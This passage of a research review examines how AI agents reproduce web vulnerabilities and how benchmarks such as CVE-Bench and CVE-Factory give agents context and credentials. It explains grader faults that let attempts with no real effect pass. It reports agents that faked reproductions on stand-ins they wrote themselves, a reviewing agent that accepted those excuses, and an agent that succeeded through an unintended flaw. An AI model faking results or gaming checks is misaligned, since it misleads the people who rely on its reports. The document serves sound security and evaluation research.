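# How missing context and credentials affect AI agents that reproduce real software vulnerabilities

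## What an agent needs to know to reproduce a vulnerability

Reproducing a vulnerability means triggering a known security flaw on the vulnerable version of the software to show that the flaw is real. Security staff have long done this by hand, and researchers now also give the job to AI agents. An agent's success depends heavily on what it has at the start, such as a description of the flaw, the source code, a running copy of the program or a password. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a command line, so that it can act, see the result and act again. The software that supplies the model's tools, prompts and memory is called an agent framework. OpenHands and SWE-agent, two frameworks for programming work, and CAI, a framework for security testing, appear often in this research.

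Most of the flaws that agents try to reproduce have an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each vulnerability its own identifier. A single catalogued flaw is also called a CVE. Each entry has a short description and a list of links. *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities* (Mu, Cuevas and colleagues, 2018) describes the text as only a high-level summary; the technical detail, if published, is in the linked bug trackers, mailing lists and blogs.

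The most useful thing a link can lead to is a proof of concept (PoC), an input or script that triggers the vulnerability, but often there is none. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (Dang, Li et al., 2025) collected 470,921 PoC reports from 13 databases and found at least one match for only 21.1% of the 234,982 CVE entries as of July 2024. The true share is probably higher, because the matching relied on CVE identifiers and fewer than one in five of the PoC reports had one.

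Defenders have practical reasons to reproduce flaws that others have found. A vendor's developers need to see the failure before they can find its cause and write a patch, and they need the PoC again to check that the patch works and that later versions don't bring the flaw back. Analysts at security firms reproduce flaws to judge how badly each one threatens their customers, which helps decide what to fix first. Vendors also tend not to act on a report that nobody can reproduce. Mu and colleagues describe how Facebook engineers set aside a report of a flaw that let attackers post on anyone's timeline because it lacked detail, and reconsidered only after someone hacked the chief executive's timeline.

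### One flaw, from report to trigger

Bookrail is an invented web application that small libraries use to run their catalogues. It has accounts for readers, librarians and administrators. Its CVE entry is one sentence: a path traversal flaw in the statistics export of Bookrail before version 3.4.2 lets authenticated users read files on the server. With a path traversal flaw, a request for a file in one folder can reach files outside it. A tester, human or agent, wants to confirm the flaw.

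The CVE entry gives the type of flaw, the vulnerable feature and the affected versions, so the tester downloads 3.4.1, the last vulnerable release. To run it, the tester needs an environment, meaning the program installed and running with its databases, services and settings. Bookrail works only with certain versions of PHP and needs a database with at least one catalogue in it. Its statistics module must also be turned on, but the module is off by default and the CVE entry doesn't mention it. A tester who leaves it off will get an error page at every attempt and may well conclude that the PoC is wrong.

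The patch that turned 3.4.1 into 3.4.2 changes a single file, and comparing the two versions shows the one field of the export request that the old code failed to check. The tester also has to work out how a request reaches that code, because Bookrail offers the export only from a statistics page for librarians. A visitor without an account gets the login form, and a reader is refused. The words "authenticated users" in the CVE entry don't show that readers are excluded. The tester therefore needs credentials, meaning whatever lets someone act as a logged-in user: a password, a session cookie or a token. Here they are a librarian's user name and password. The server returns a session cookie in exchange, and the tester must send it with every later request.

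The tester uses all this to write the PoC, a short script that logs in and sends one altered export request. Writing it requires knowing, for example, which command-line tool keeps a cookie between requests and what people have done about similar flaws in other programs.

The script runs without an error, but that proves little, since a server can return its login page with the same success code as a real answer. An oracle is the automatic check that decides whether the PoC triggered the vulnerability. Before the test, the tester put a file containing a random string outside the export folder, and the oracle searches the server's answer for that string. It finds the string, and the same script returns nothing from version 3.4.2, which is good evidence that the string came out through this flaw and no other. Published reports rarely include an oracle. Dang and colleagues found one in 0.8%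 of the PoC reports they examined.

### Five kinds of context

Context is everything that the agent has at the start, instructions included. The facts in the Bookrail case fall into five kinds:

- what the flaw is: its type, the feature and versions it affects, and what happens when someone triggers it;
- where it is in the code, down to the file and line if possible, and how a request gets there;
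- how to build and configure the target;
- how to log in, and with what role;
- know-how, such as tools and example PoCs for similar flaws.

These kinds of information overlap somewhat. A patch shows where the flaw is, and a careful reader will usually also learn from it what the flaw is.

To reproduce a web vulnerability, an agent needs to know where the flawed code is and how to reach it. *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes vulnerability context from navigation context. Vulnerability context is the flawed code and the path that an attacker's input takes through it. Navigation context is the route from a publicly accessible page to that code, including the conditions along the way. An agent can have the exact line and still not know which page to start from. Even so, when Mu and colleagues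 asked 43 security professionals what a report should contain, 18 named the exact location of the vulnerable code, more than named any other item.

Build settings can determine whether a vulnerability can be reproduced. *RoBin* (2021), a paper on flaws that appear only under certain configurations, treats the precise build configuration as the vital and often missing fact. Mu and colleagues describe a PHP flaw, CVE-2013-7226, that needs a build that includes an image library. Without that library, the PoC produces an error about an undefined function. They also describe three flaws that were reported in coreutils 8.6, a set of basic Linux commands, but turned out to exist only where the Linux distributor SUSE had added its own patch.

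Logins are easy to overlook because much of the older work on reproduction did not need them. *ARVO* (2024), which describes an atlas of reproducible flaws in open-source software, lists the resources that help: descriptions, source code, the environment, build scripts, an example of the vulnerable program, PoC inputs and patches. The list covers most other kinds of context but omits credentials. This omission would probably be serious for web applications, since the agents in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) failed almost completely without help logging in.

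### Absent facts and facts the agent can get

An agent can sometimes obtain a fact that its instructions leave out. Suppose nobody gives the agent a Bookrail password. If the site allows registration, the agent can create an account in a minute, but the account will have the reader role, which is the wrong one, and only an administrator can promote it. If the agent installed Bookrail itself, it chose the administrator's password during installation and has the login it needs. If someone else set up the copy, registration is off, and the agent cannot access the server's files, then the password really is missing, and the agent could get in only through a lucky guess or some other flaw.

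An experimenter could label all of these "no credentials", but the results would mean quite different things. Failure on the copy that the agent installed reflects on the agent, because it had the means and did not use them, while failure on the closed copy is mainly due to the test.

The other kinds of context have the same ambiguity. An agent without a description may be able to read the patch. An agent without build instructions may find them in the program's documentation, and one with internet access may find somebody's finished PoC, which changes the task. The available context also depends on the date. Zhao and colleagues describe a sequence in which a brief advisory appears first, the vendor releases a patch within days, and, if the software is open source, analysts later work with the full vulnerable code.

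The broadest of these differences is whether the agent receives information about what the vulnerability is. Researchers call the setting "one-day" if it does and "zero-day" if it doesn't. Zhao and colleagues use "1-day" more narrowly, for flaws with a published patch, so readers can't rely on the label alone to know what information an agent had.

### How people fare with incomplete reports

People also fail to reproduce vulnerabilities when reports are incomplete, and Mu and colleagues measured how often. They randomly sampled CVE entries from 2001 to 2017 on memory errors in Linux software, which let an attacker corrupt a program's memory and make it crash or worse. The sample contained 291 CVEs with available source code. They added 77 flaws without CVE identifiers from ExploitDB, an archive of public exploits, for a total of 368.

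Five experienced analysts then tried to reproduce each flaw using only the information in the reports and a set of common-sense default guesses. If a report named no operating system, they used a Linux release from about the year of the report. If it gave no build options, they ran the standard build commands, and if it did not explain how to use the PoC, they inferred this from the file type. A crash counted as success. An attempt automatically counted as a failure if the software version or the PoC was missing.

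The analysts tested the five websites that CVE entries in the sample cited most, and no site on its own let them reproduce even half of the CVEs it covered. They reproduced 4.5% of the CVEs covered by SecurityTracker and 43.8% of those covered by OpenWall, the best of the five, but OpenWall covered only about half of the sample. Of all 291 CVEs, they reproduced 23.0% with the best single site, 43.3% with the five sites together, and 62.5% with all references, including the references inside those references, which involved thousands of web pages. They also reproduced 20 of the 77 flaws without a CVE identifier, for a total of 202 of 368, or 54.9%.

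Most reports had gaps even when every source was combined. The table shows how many cases Mu and colleagues found to be missing each detail.

| Missing detail | All cases (368) | Successes (202) | Failures (166) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation options | 350 (95.1%) | 195 | 155 |
| Software configuration | 323 (87.7%) | 190 | 133 |
| How to verify success | 132 (35.8%) | 45 | 87 |
| How to trigger the flaw with the PoC | 97 (26.4%) | 14 | 83 |
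| Operating system | 84 (22.8%) | 35 | 49 |
| PoC file | 43 (11.7%) | 0 | 43 |
| Software version | 1 (0.3%) | 0 | 1 |

The details that reports omit most often are mostly not the ones whose absence makes reproduction fail. Installation options were missing in nearly every case, but the standard commands were good enough in more than half of those cases. The trigger method was missing in only 97 cases, and reproduction succeeded in 14 of them. No case missing the PoC file or the software version succeeded, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the study's rules made success impossible in those cases.

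The analysts then dropped the restrictions and went back to the 166 failures with debuggers, source code and search engines. They reproduced 151 of them, which raised the overall success rate to 95.9%. Much of the missing information was therefore recoverable, but the work took another 2,000 hours, about twelve per case. The default way of using the PoC had been wrong in 74 cases, the installation options had been wrong in 43, and the PoC had been faulty or missing in 38. In 68 of the 74 cases with a wrong trigger method, the analysts found the right one by reading reports on similar flaws, usually in different software.

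The same analysts, working on the same flaws, therefore provide two possible human baselines for agents, 54.9% and 95.9%. The lower figure is the fairer comparison for an agent that may use only what it receives, and the higher one is fairer for an agent that is free to search and experiment, provided that it gets about as much time as the analysts had.

Dang and colleagues offer a newer baseline with a wider range of flaws: 150 CVEs of 32 types, each with at least one PoC report. Their participants (ten according to the body of the paper, eight according to the abstract) reproduced 42 of the 150 (28.0%) from the reports alone and 118 (78.7%) after extra work. Of the 76 additional successes, 27 came from merging several reports on the same flaw. The other 49 came with the help of a language model, which filled in missing details, diagnosed errors or rewrote an obsolete PoC, so the second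 figure is not a purely human result.

The type of PoC made a large difference. Where it was a piece of code, the participants succeeded directly in 34 of 83 cases. Where it was a web address, an input or a series of steps to carry out by hand, they succeeded in 8 of 67. Dang and colleagues suspect that people who write reports of this second sort assume a reader who already knows the system, and leave out steps accordingly. The environment was the main obstacle at the end, accounting for 22 of the 32 final failures; some of the software was closed-source, and some vulnerable versions had vanished from the internet. (The reasons that the paper itemises add up to only 16, so the exact split deserves some caution.)

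Neither study counted missing logins. Mu and colleagues had little reason to, since their default ways of triggering a memory error, such as feeding the program a malformed file, involve no account. Dang and colleagues checked PoC reports for nine components, including the test platform, software version and trigger steps, but not credentials. If a report didn't mention that the tester had to log in as a librarian, they would at best have recorded its steps as incomplete.

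## How the benchmarks are built and what they give the agent

A benchmark for vulnerability reproduction is a fixed set of known flaws, each with a copy of the vulnerable program and an oracle, so that researchers can give different agents the same test. The builders first have to reproduce every flaw themselves. For *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), this typically took 5 to 24 person-hours for each of the 40 web vulnerabilities. Hand-built benchmarks therefore stay small, and they contain only flaws that their builders managed to set up.

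### From 744 candidates to 80 vulnerabilities

Liu and colleagues drew their benchmark from OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software. They searched its entries for Git projects, using the names of seven types of web flaw as keywords. They took only flaws disclosed "after 2024", which probably means from 2024 onwards, since the CVEs they give as examples have 2024 numbers. The search returned 744 candidates.

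They then dropped every project with a repository larger than 30 MB to keep the test environments manageable. This removed 70% of the candidates and left 224. Applications with large repositories often have many components and are hard to install, so the remaining projects are probably easier to install than web software in general. Size is a rough guide, though, because a simple program with a folder of photographs can also exceed 30 MB.

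Three more criteria reduced the 224 candidates to 80. The flaw had to affect a web application, the application's repository had to be accessible and contain the exact vulnerable version with all its source code, and the report had to date from after 2024. The original search already required that date range, so the last criterion should have removed few candidates. Liu and colleagues don't say how many each criterion removed.

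None of the keywords refers to a flaw in a login or permission check, so a CVE about missing authentication could enter the set only if its record also mentioned one of the seven types.

| Type of flaw | What an attacker can do | CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (XSS) | Run a script in another user's browser | 19 |
| Server-side request forgery (SSRF) | Make the server send requests to an address of the attacker's choice | 13 |
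| Remote code execution (RCE) | Run code on the server | 12 |
| SQL injection | Change the queries that the program sends to its database | 12 |
| Path traversal | Reach files outside the permitted folder | 11 |
| Prototype pollution | Alter the template from which a JavaScript program makes its objects | 8 |
| Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) | Make a logged-in user's browser send a request that the user didn't intend | 5 |

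The counts in the table are inferred from the success percentages that Liu and colleagues report for each type. They are the smallest group sizes that fit those percentages, and they add up to 80. Some groups are so small that a single case changes the success rate a lot. For example, one more success among the five CSRF flaws would raise the rate by 20 percentage points.

For each CVE, Liu and colleagues fetched the report and checked out the vulnerable commit, the version of the project's files just before the patch. They compared this version with the patched one and recorded the changed files, functions and lines as the correct location of the flaw. This is a sensible shortcut, but a patch may also tidy up unrelated code or block an attack away from the original mistake, so an agent could understand the flaw and still name a line that counts as wrong.

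Liu and colleagues next built the environments with Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs into a container that runs the same way on different machines. They wrote the configuration for each application by hand and checked that they could reproduce the flaw in its environment. Then they made the PoCs, each with an oracle, adapting the published PoC if the report had one and otherwise writing their own. The CSRF PoCs are web pages, the prototype pollution PoCs are JavaScript programs, and the rest are Python scripts that send web requests.

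A finished entry contains the vulnerable code, the Docker files and setup scripts, the PoC with its oracle, the CVE's description, and the flaw's location. Liu and colleagues list no field for accounts or for the role an attacker needs. Where a flaw requires a login, the setup scripts or the PoC presumably supply the account, and a user of the dataset can't easily pick out those flaws.

### Letting agents build the tasks

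Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Factory*, gave the construction work itself to agents. Their system takes a CVE record and divides the job into six stages, each with its own agent:

1. One agent collects information from the web.
2. Another writes the task description, the tests and a reference fix.
3. A third builds the environment without seeing the tests or the fix, so that it can't tailor the environment to them.
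4. A fourth makes sure that the tests detect the flaw in the running program and that the program otherwise works.
5. A fifth makes sure that the reference fix removes the flaw.
6. The last checks the whole package, including for fake code and leaked answers.

Scripts decide whether a stage's result is acceptable, because an agent's assessment of its own work is unreliable. The average time per CVE was 48 minutes.

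Luo and colleagues compared the results with PatchEval, a collection of 230 CVEs that experts had reproduced by hand. They could run 215 of them. The agents' fixes passed the experts' tests in 95.35% of cases, and the experts' fixes worked in the agents' environments in 96.13%, excluding cases where the agents' tests were clearly stricter. The agents' tests had a lower pass rate, 54.88%, on the experts' unpatched environments. Luo and colleagues attribute the lower rate to stricter security criteria and to tests that exercise the whole running system instead of one part.

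At least one case supports this explanation. CVE-2021-21384 is a command injection flaw in a library for both Unix and Windows, but the fix in PatchEval corrected only the Unix code. Its tests also covered only Unix, so they passed. The agents' tests covered Windows too and exposed the omission, which shows that an oracle made by experts can also be incomplete.

A harder trial used 554 CVEs published between May and December 2025. Luo and colleagues first scored candidate CVEs by how easy they would probably be to reproduce. A public PoC or exploit link added 30 points and a patch link added 15. Python and JavaScript programs got more points than C programs, while firmware lost 50. The researchers then sampled for variety and had a language model remove unsuitable cases. The selection therefore favours CVEs with plenty of public information, which is a problem for learning how agents perform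 without it.

CVE-Factory reported success on 499 of the 554, but human reviewers rejected 187 of these. In 94 of the rejected cases, the agents had demonstrated the flaw on a stand-in they wrote themselves instead of on the real target (simulation substitution). The real software was unavailable in 42 of the 94, for example because its repository no longer existed. Another 51 tests only searched the source code for a pattern, and 24 environments contained the fix.

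That leaves 312 verified reproductions, or 56.3% of all attempts. Luo and colleagues report 66.2%, which they say excludes objectively irreproducible cases. They would get this figure by excluding 42 cases with unavailable software, 35 failures caused by their own parsing scripts and 6 caused by outside problems such as network timeouts. A failure in the system's own scripts does not make a vulnerability irreproducible, so 56.3% seems the fairer measure of how often the system worked.

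The final agent had instructions to remove fake code, but it sometimes accepted an earlier agent's excuse that the real program was too complex. Luo and colleagues later wrote a separate judging prompt with instructions to disregard such excuses. Judgments made with the first version wrongly accepted 16 of 70 cases, while those made with the revised version matched human reviewers' judgments on all 500 CVEs tested.

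LiveCVEBench, built from the verified cases, has 190 tasks in 14 programming languages and is meant to grow as new CVEs appear. An agent passes a task by fixing a flaw rather than triggering it, so the scores don't measure reproduction. However, both kinds of test require an agent to find the relevant code and understand what is wrong with it.

### What the agent receives at the start

Benchmark builders know much more about each vulnerability than they tell the agent. The table shows what the agent receives at the start in three benchmarks. Liu and colleagues use four separate tasks, three of which each cover a single stage of the work. They give the agent the correct results of the earlier stages for these three tasks, a technique called ground-truth injection.

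| Benchmark and task | About the flaw | Source code | Running target | Accounts or credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, environment setup | Nothing | Yes | No, the agent builds it | None listed |
| Liu and colleagues, finding the flaw | CVE description | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| Liu and colleagues, writing the PoC | Exact file and line | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| Liu and colleagues, end to end | CVE description | Yes | No, the agent builds it | None listed |
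| CVE-Bench, zero-day | Nothing | No | Yes | Administrator's user name; name and password for an ordinary account |
| CVE-Bench, one-day | CVE description | No | Yes | Same as zero-day |
| LiveCVEBench, repair | Bug report in a user's words | Yes | Yes | No application account in the published example |

As with the Bookrail copies, "None listed" matters less when the agent installs the application itself, as it does in the end-to-end task. In the PoC task, the agent works on the researchers' copy. It may find a password in the code or configuration files, but otherwise it may have to register an account or guess a password.

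It is also unclear how much information the agent receives in the end-to-end task. Liu and colleagues write that the task supplies only the source code and the CVE description, yet they also list "reproduction steps" among the contents of the standard prompt. These may be only the stages that the agent should work through, which would reveal little, but if they come from the vulnerability report, the agent gets considerably more help than the task description suggests.

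Every CVE-Bench prompt lists eight possible goals, one of which is to raise an ordinary user's privileges as far as possible. The prompt has to identify that user, so it includes a user name and password. For a WordPress site that hosts online courses, the user name is "instructor", and the prompt also tells the agent to act as an instructor. For Spin, a tool for running web programs, the user name is "username" and the password is "password", which look like placeholders. All three published prompts add that the agent must create the account if it does not exist.

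An agent that reads the list carefully may therefore have a working login for every other goal as well, or may need to register first. It does not have the administrator's password, however. Zhu and colleagues set that password to a random string and forbid the agent to guess passwords by brute force.

LiveCVEBench's published example concerns Creta Testimonial Showcase, a WordPress plugin that lets users with editor access run files they shouldn't be able to reach. The prompt is written like a complaint from a site owner, but it also names the faulty file and function, whereas the CVE description gives only the type of flaw, the affected versions and the required role. The prompt contains no WordPress login. The agent can read and change the plugin's code without one, but it would need an editor account to test its repair through the website.

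Credentials matter less in some other benchmarks. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CyberGym and SEC-bench as tests in which agents write PoCs from source repositories. According to Liu and colleagues, SEC-bench takes its material from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for bugs by feeding malformed inputs to open-source programs. Programs tested this way usually have no accounts, so the prompt doesn't need to give the agent credentials.

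### How a severity threshold hides the login problem

CVE-Bench covers web applications, where logins are common, but its selection rule excludes many flaws that require a login. Zhu and colleagues considered CVEs published between 1 May and 14 June 2024. They kept those that affected free, open-source web applications, did not depend on a particular platform, and could be reproduced by the team. They also required a "critical" rating, a score of at least 9.0 out of 10 in version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

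FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, publishes the formula. The score combines the damage that a flaw can do with the ease of exploiting it, and a flaw is harder to exploit if the attacker needs an account. Take a flaw that does the greatest possible damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Anyone with an ordinary login can exploit it over the network, without special conditions or another user's help, but its effects stay within the vulnerable component. High damage has a weight of 0.56 in each of the three categories, so:

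- impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44) = 5.87
- exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84
- score = 5.87 + 2.84 = 8.71, which the rules round up to 8.8

The factors after 8.22 stand for network access, low attack complexity, the need for an ordinary login, and no action by another user. If the attacker needs no login, 0.62 becomes 0.85, which raises exploitability to 3.89 and the score to 9.8. The two flaws do the same damage, but only the one that requires no login qualifies for CVE-Bench.

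A flaw that needs a login can still qualify if it affects something beyond the vulnerable component, such as another system that trusts it. CVSS uses a different formula for such flaws and gives them higher scores. These are the maximum scores:

| What the attacker needs | Effects stay within the component | Effects reach beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| No login | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Ordinary login | 8.8 | 9.9 |
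| Administrator's login | 7.2 | 9.1 |

The flaw in Creta Testimonial Showcase has a severity score of 7.2, so CVE-Bench's threshold would exclude it. The flaw lets an attacker run code on the server, but the attacker must already be an editor, and 7.2 is the maximum for a flaw that requires high privileges and whose effects stay within the vulnerable component. Luo and colleagues also consider severity, but only as one part of a selection score, where the difference between a severity of 8.8 and 9.8 is worth two points.

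By their official ratings, at most 18 of the 40 CVE-Bench tasks need a login. In Zhu and colleagues' full list, 21 of the CVEs score 9.8 and one scores 10.0, and no combination of ratings that includes a login produces either score. Each of the other 18 could need a login or not. Twelve of them score 9.1, for example, which can mean that the flaw requires an administrator's login, or that it requires no login and does no damage to availability. Only the detailed ratings behind each score would show how many of the 18 need a login.

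Zhu and colleagues mention that 24 of the applications have a login interface and a separate database. An application with a login form can still have a flaw that anyone can exploit without logging in, so this is not a count of the flaws that require a login.

Official ratings can be wrong, too. CVE-2024-37831, an SQL injection flaw in a payroll system, is rated 9.8, which implies that no login is needed. But Zhu and colleagues describe the login form as the main entry point to all the site's other functions. The vulnerable page is one of those functions, so an agent might well have to get past the form first.

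### When the oracle accepts the wrong result

CVE-Bench's oracle, which Zhu and colleagues call a grader, runs in the same container as the web application. It checks for eight outcomes:

- the site no longer responds;
- the agent has sent in the contents of a secret file;
- a new file exists in a particular place on the server;
- somebody has changed the database;
- the agent has sent in the contents of a secret database table;
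- somebody has logged in as administrator;
- an ordinary user has become an administrator;
- the server has sent a request to a forbidden address.

Any of the eight counts as success, however the agent achieved it. One flaw often allows several attacks, so this rule avoids penalising an agent for choosing an unexpected one. But it also means the agent doesn't have to use the flaw in the CVE. In the payroll case, an agent built with the AutoGPT framework never exploited the page named in the description. Instead, it found an easier SQL injection flaw in the login form and got in as administrator, which is a real attack but doesn't reproduce CVE-2024-37831.

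Some attempts graded as successes were not real attacks. Fan and colleagues summarise a 2025 audit of agent benchmarks that found two faults in CVE-Bench's graders. The audit team included some of CVE-Bench's builders. One fault involved a form of SQL injection in which the attacker makes the database pause and infers information from the delay. The grader searched the database log for the pause command, but a logged command has not necessarily been executed, so an agent could pass with an attack that had no effect.

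The other fault was that the agent could contact the forbidden address directly, because it was on the same network. The web application was supposed to send the request, but the grader recorded a success when a request arrived, even if the agent had done nothing to the application.

Fan and colleagues estimate the best one-day results before and after the corrections as follows.

| Fault | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | Five attempts, before | Five attempts, after |
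|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database pause | 29% | 7% | 57.5% | 12.5% |
| Request to forbidden address | 8% | 7% | 22.5% | 12.5% |

If these estimates are right, the faulty pause check accounted for most of the apparent success with five attempts. But they are approximate and don't entirely agree with the audit's other figures. The audit put the overestimate from the pause check at 32.5%, while the difference in the table is 45 percentage points. The reported drop of 10% for the forbidden address does match the difference for five attempts.

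Version 2.0 of CVE-Bench included corrections from the audit. In version 2.1, running code on the server replaced file upload as a sign of success. Fan and colleagues still found a problem in version 2.1. For WordPress tasks, the grader compared the site's final state with its starting state, but it could record the starting state before WordPress had finished setting up its database. It could then count WordPress's own setup changes as the agent's work. The error could affect the 11 of 40 tasks that use WordPress. Fan and colleagues fixed it by making the grader wait until the setup was complete.

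A CVE-Bench score therefore means little without the version number. Fan and colleagues report that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex gives a success rate of 90% on version 1.0, using 34 of the 40 tasks. Their own best result on version 2.1, with different models and the CVE description supplied, was 45%. The models may account for much of this gap, but the graders and tasks also differ, so these two scores aren't enough to tell how much.

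Liu and colleagues relied less on automatic checks. Their agents had to write an oracle along with each PoC, and an agent that misunderstands the flaw will probably make the same mistake in the oracle. The researchers therefore checked by hand whether each PoC had triggered the vulnerability. Manual checking is slower but would catch mistakes like those in CVE-Bench, if the reviewers know the application well.

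### What the model already remembers

An agent may also have information that the benchmark's builders never gave it, because the public text and code used to train its language model can include CVE entries, patches and finished PoCs. If the model has memorized the vulnerable file or the attack, a test that withholds the description no longer measures what the agent can do without that information.

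Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Many of their CVEs were public before the tested models' training cutoffs. The researchers kept specific PoCs out of their prompts but could not remove any that the models had memorized.

Luo and colleagues looked for signs of such an effect in LiveCVEBench. They tested ten models in several agent frameworks and split each model's tasks into CVEs published before and after the model's release. All the models did worse on the later CVEs, except Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the Terminus-2 framework.

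Luo and colleagues think the models find the right part of the code sooner for earlier CVEs because they know the older versions of the software well, even if they don't remember the patches. In the agents' logs, Qwen3-Coder made its first successful edit after an average of 6.4 steps for the earlier CVEs and 10.3 for the later ones. GPT-5.1-Codex began editing by step 6 on one earlier CVE, while on a later one it spent 34 steps exploring and ran out of time.

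Familiarity with the code can substitute for some of the context that an experimenter withholds, such as the location of the flaw or how a request reaches it. This familiarity is harder to exclude than a memorised PoC, because even a new CVE may be in software that has been public for years.

The before-and-after comparison uses different vulnerabilities in each group, and Luo and colleagues say that the kinds of flaws being reported are changing, so the later tasks may simply be harder. The later group is also likely to be small for models released late in 2025, because the CVEs stop in December. On the other hand, a model's training data ends some time before its release, so some of the "before" CVEs were probably new to the model too, which would make the measured difference too small.

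Memorisation is a growing problem for benchmarks with a fixed set of CVEs. The CVEs in CVE-Bench all date from six weeks in 2024. The four models that Fan and colleagues tested on it came out between July 2025 and February 2026, so their training data could have included the vulnerabilities, the patches and even the published benchmark. When one of these models succeeds in the zero-day setting, the result doesn't show whether the agent discovered the flaw or reproduced it from training data.

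## Experiments that withhold login credentials

Most benchmarks give every agent the same help with logging in, so their scores can't show how much that help matters. Liu and colleagues varied it in a small experiment within their larger study. They took 12 SQL injection CVEs and tested agents on them under three conditions:

- the researchers supplied a login token, a string that the server accepts as proof that someone has already logged in;
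- the researchers told the agent to log in by itself;
- the researchers gave no help with logging in.

The experiments combined three frameworks (OpenHands, SWE-agent and CAI) with three mid-2025 models. The table shows the trigger rate, which is how often the PoC set off the vulnerability. The numbers in brackets are counts out of 12, inferred from the percentages.

| Framework | Model | Token supplied | Agent logs in | No login information |
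|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4 | 67% (8) | 50% (6) | 8% (1) |
| OpenHands | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% (7) | 42% (5) | 8% (1) |
| OpenHands | GPT-4.1 | 50% (6) | 33% (4) | 0% (0) |
| SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% (7) | 33% (4) | 8% (1) |
| SWE-agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% (6) | 25% (3) | 0% (0) |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4.1 | 42% (5) | 17% (2) | 0% (0) |
| CAI | Claude Sonnet 4 | 50% (6) | 25% (3) | 0% (0) |
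| CAI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42% (5) | 17% (2) | 0% (0) |
| CAI | GPT-4.1 | 33% (4) | 8% (1) | 0% (0) |
| All nine | | 50% (54 of 108) | 28% (30 of 108) | 3% (3 of 108) |

OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 67% of attempts when it had a token, 50% when it had to log in, and 8% when it had no login information. Success rates fell at both steps for all nine combinations of agent and model. Even with a token, half of all attempts across the combinations failed, so the agents had other problems besides logging in.

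### The published average and the table disagree

Liu and colleagues write that leaving the login to the agent reduced success by 33.3% on average, to between 25% and 50%. Neither figure matches their table, where total successes fall from 54 to 30, a loss of 22 percentage points, or 44% of the original rate. Averaging the nine relative losses instead gives 47%. With no login information, only 3 of the 54 successes remain, a loss of 94%.

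The sentence may describe only Claude Sonnet 4, because the range of 25% to 50% fits that model's three rows, while the full table runs from 8% to 50%. But the loss for those three rows is 38%, and the only row with a loss of exactly one third is OpenHands with GPT-4.1. The abstract gives the loss as "over 33.3%", which is true but makes the effect look smaller than it was.

When agents had to log in themselves, the number of successes lost differed between frameworks but not between models. Each model lost 8 successes across the three frameworks. OpenHands lost 6 across the three models, while SWE-agent and CAI lost 9 each. CAI kept the smallest share of its successes, although it is the security framework of the three. This could mean that the framework matters more for logging in than the model does, but a difference of three successes is weak evidence.

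The counts are also more regular than results from small samples usually are. Both with a token and with self-login, Claude Sonnet 4 triggered exactly one more flaw than Gemini 2.5 Pro in every framework, and Gemini triggered exactly one more than GPT-4.1. This could happen if the 12 flaws run from easy to hard and each weaker combination of framework and model also fails on the hardest remaining one. Checking that would require the results for each CVE, which the paper doesn't include. The order of the models is also unexpected, because GPT-4.1 triggered more flaws than Gemini in all three frameworks on the full benchmark of 80.

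### What each condition withheld

The three conditions differ in both the access and the information they give the agent. A token provides a working session and also indicates that one is needed. An agent that has to log in has the same indication but must obtain the session. An agent with no login information may fail to identify the missing login as the problem.

| Condition | Working session | Knows that a login is needed | User name and password |
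|---|---|---|---|
| Token supplied | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Agent logs in | No | Yes | Not stated |
| No login information | No | Only if it finds out | Presumably not |

How to interpret the 22-point loss depends on whether the agents in the second condition had a user name and password. If they did, the loss came from having to log in. Otherwise, the agents also had to obtain an account, which makes their 30 successes more impressive.

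How to interpret the next step, where successes fell from 30 to 3, also depends on whether the agents had a password before that step. If no agent had one in either condition, the two prompts may have differed only in an instruction to log in, and that instruction would account for nearly all the successes. Anyone running such agents could then recover much of the loss by adding a sentence to the prompt. If the password was removed along with the instruction, the agents in the third condition lacked a password that they might have had no way to get.

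Liu and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to discover authentication on their own and depend on explicit guidance. That conclusion fits the first interpretation better, but it's hard to be sure without seeing the three prompts.

### How much twelve flaws can show

A result from 12 flaws is consistent with a wide range of success rates. The 95% confidence intervals below use the Wilson method and apply to a single row of the table.

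| Flaws triggered | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 12 | 67% | 39% to 86% |
| 6 of 12 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 1 of 12 | 8% | 1.5% to 35% |
| 0 of 12 | 0% | 0% to 24% |

For OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4, the drop from eight successes to one is unlikely to be due to chance. The intervals don't overlap, and a paired test, which is possible because both conditions use the same flaws, gives a probability of 0.02 to 0.04 that chance alone would produce a difference this large. The exact value depends on whether the one flaw reproduced without login information was also among the eight reproduced with it.

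The drop from eight to six is not statistically significant, since chance would produce a difference of that size at least half the time. The drop from six to one is borderline, with a probability of 0.06 to 0.13 of arising by chance.

The nine rows cover the same 12 flaws, so pooling them does not give 108 independent attempts. A single application with an awkward login page can make all nine combinations fail. The drop from token to self-login appears in every row, so it is probably real for these 12 flaws, but its size could be quite different for another 12.

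The number of attempts behind each count is also unclear. Liu and colleagues report running every experiment three times and averaging the results. An average over three runs on 12 flaws can be any multiple of 1/36, such as 64% or 61%, yet all 27 cells in the table are multiples of 1/12. Either this experiment had only one run, or the researchers combined the runs in some other way, for example by counting a flaw if any of the three attempts triggered it, which would make the rates higher than those of a single attempt.

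### The SQL injection flaws in the full benchmark

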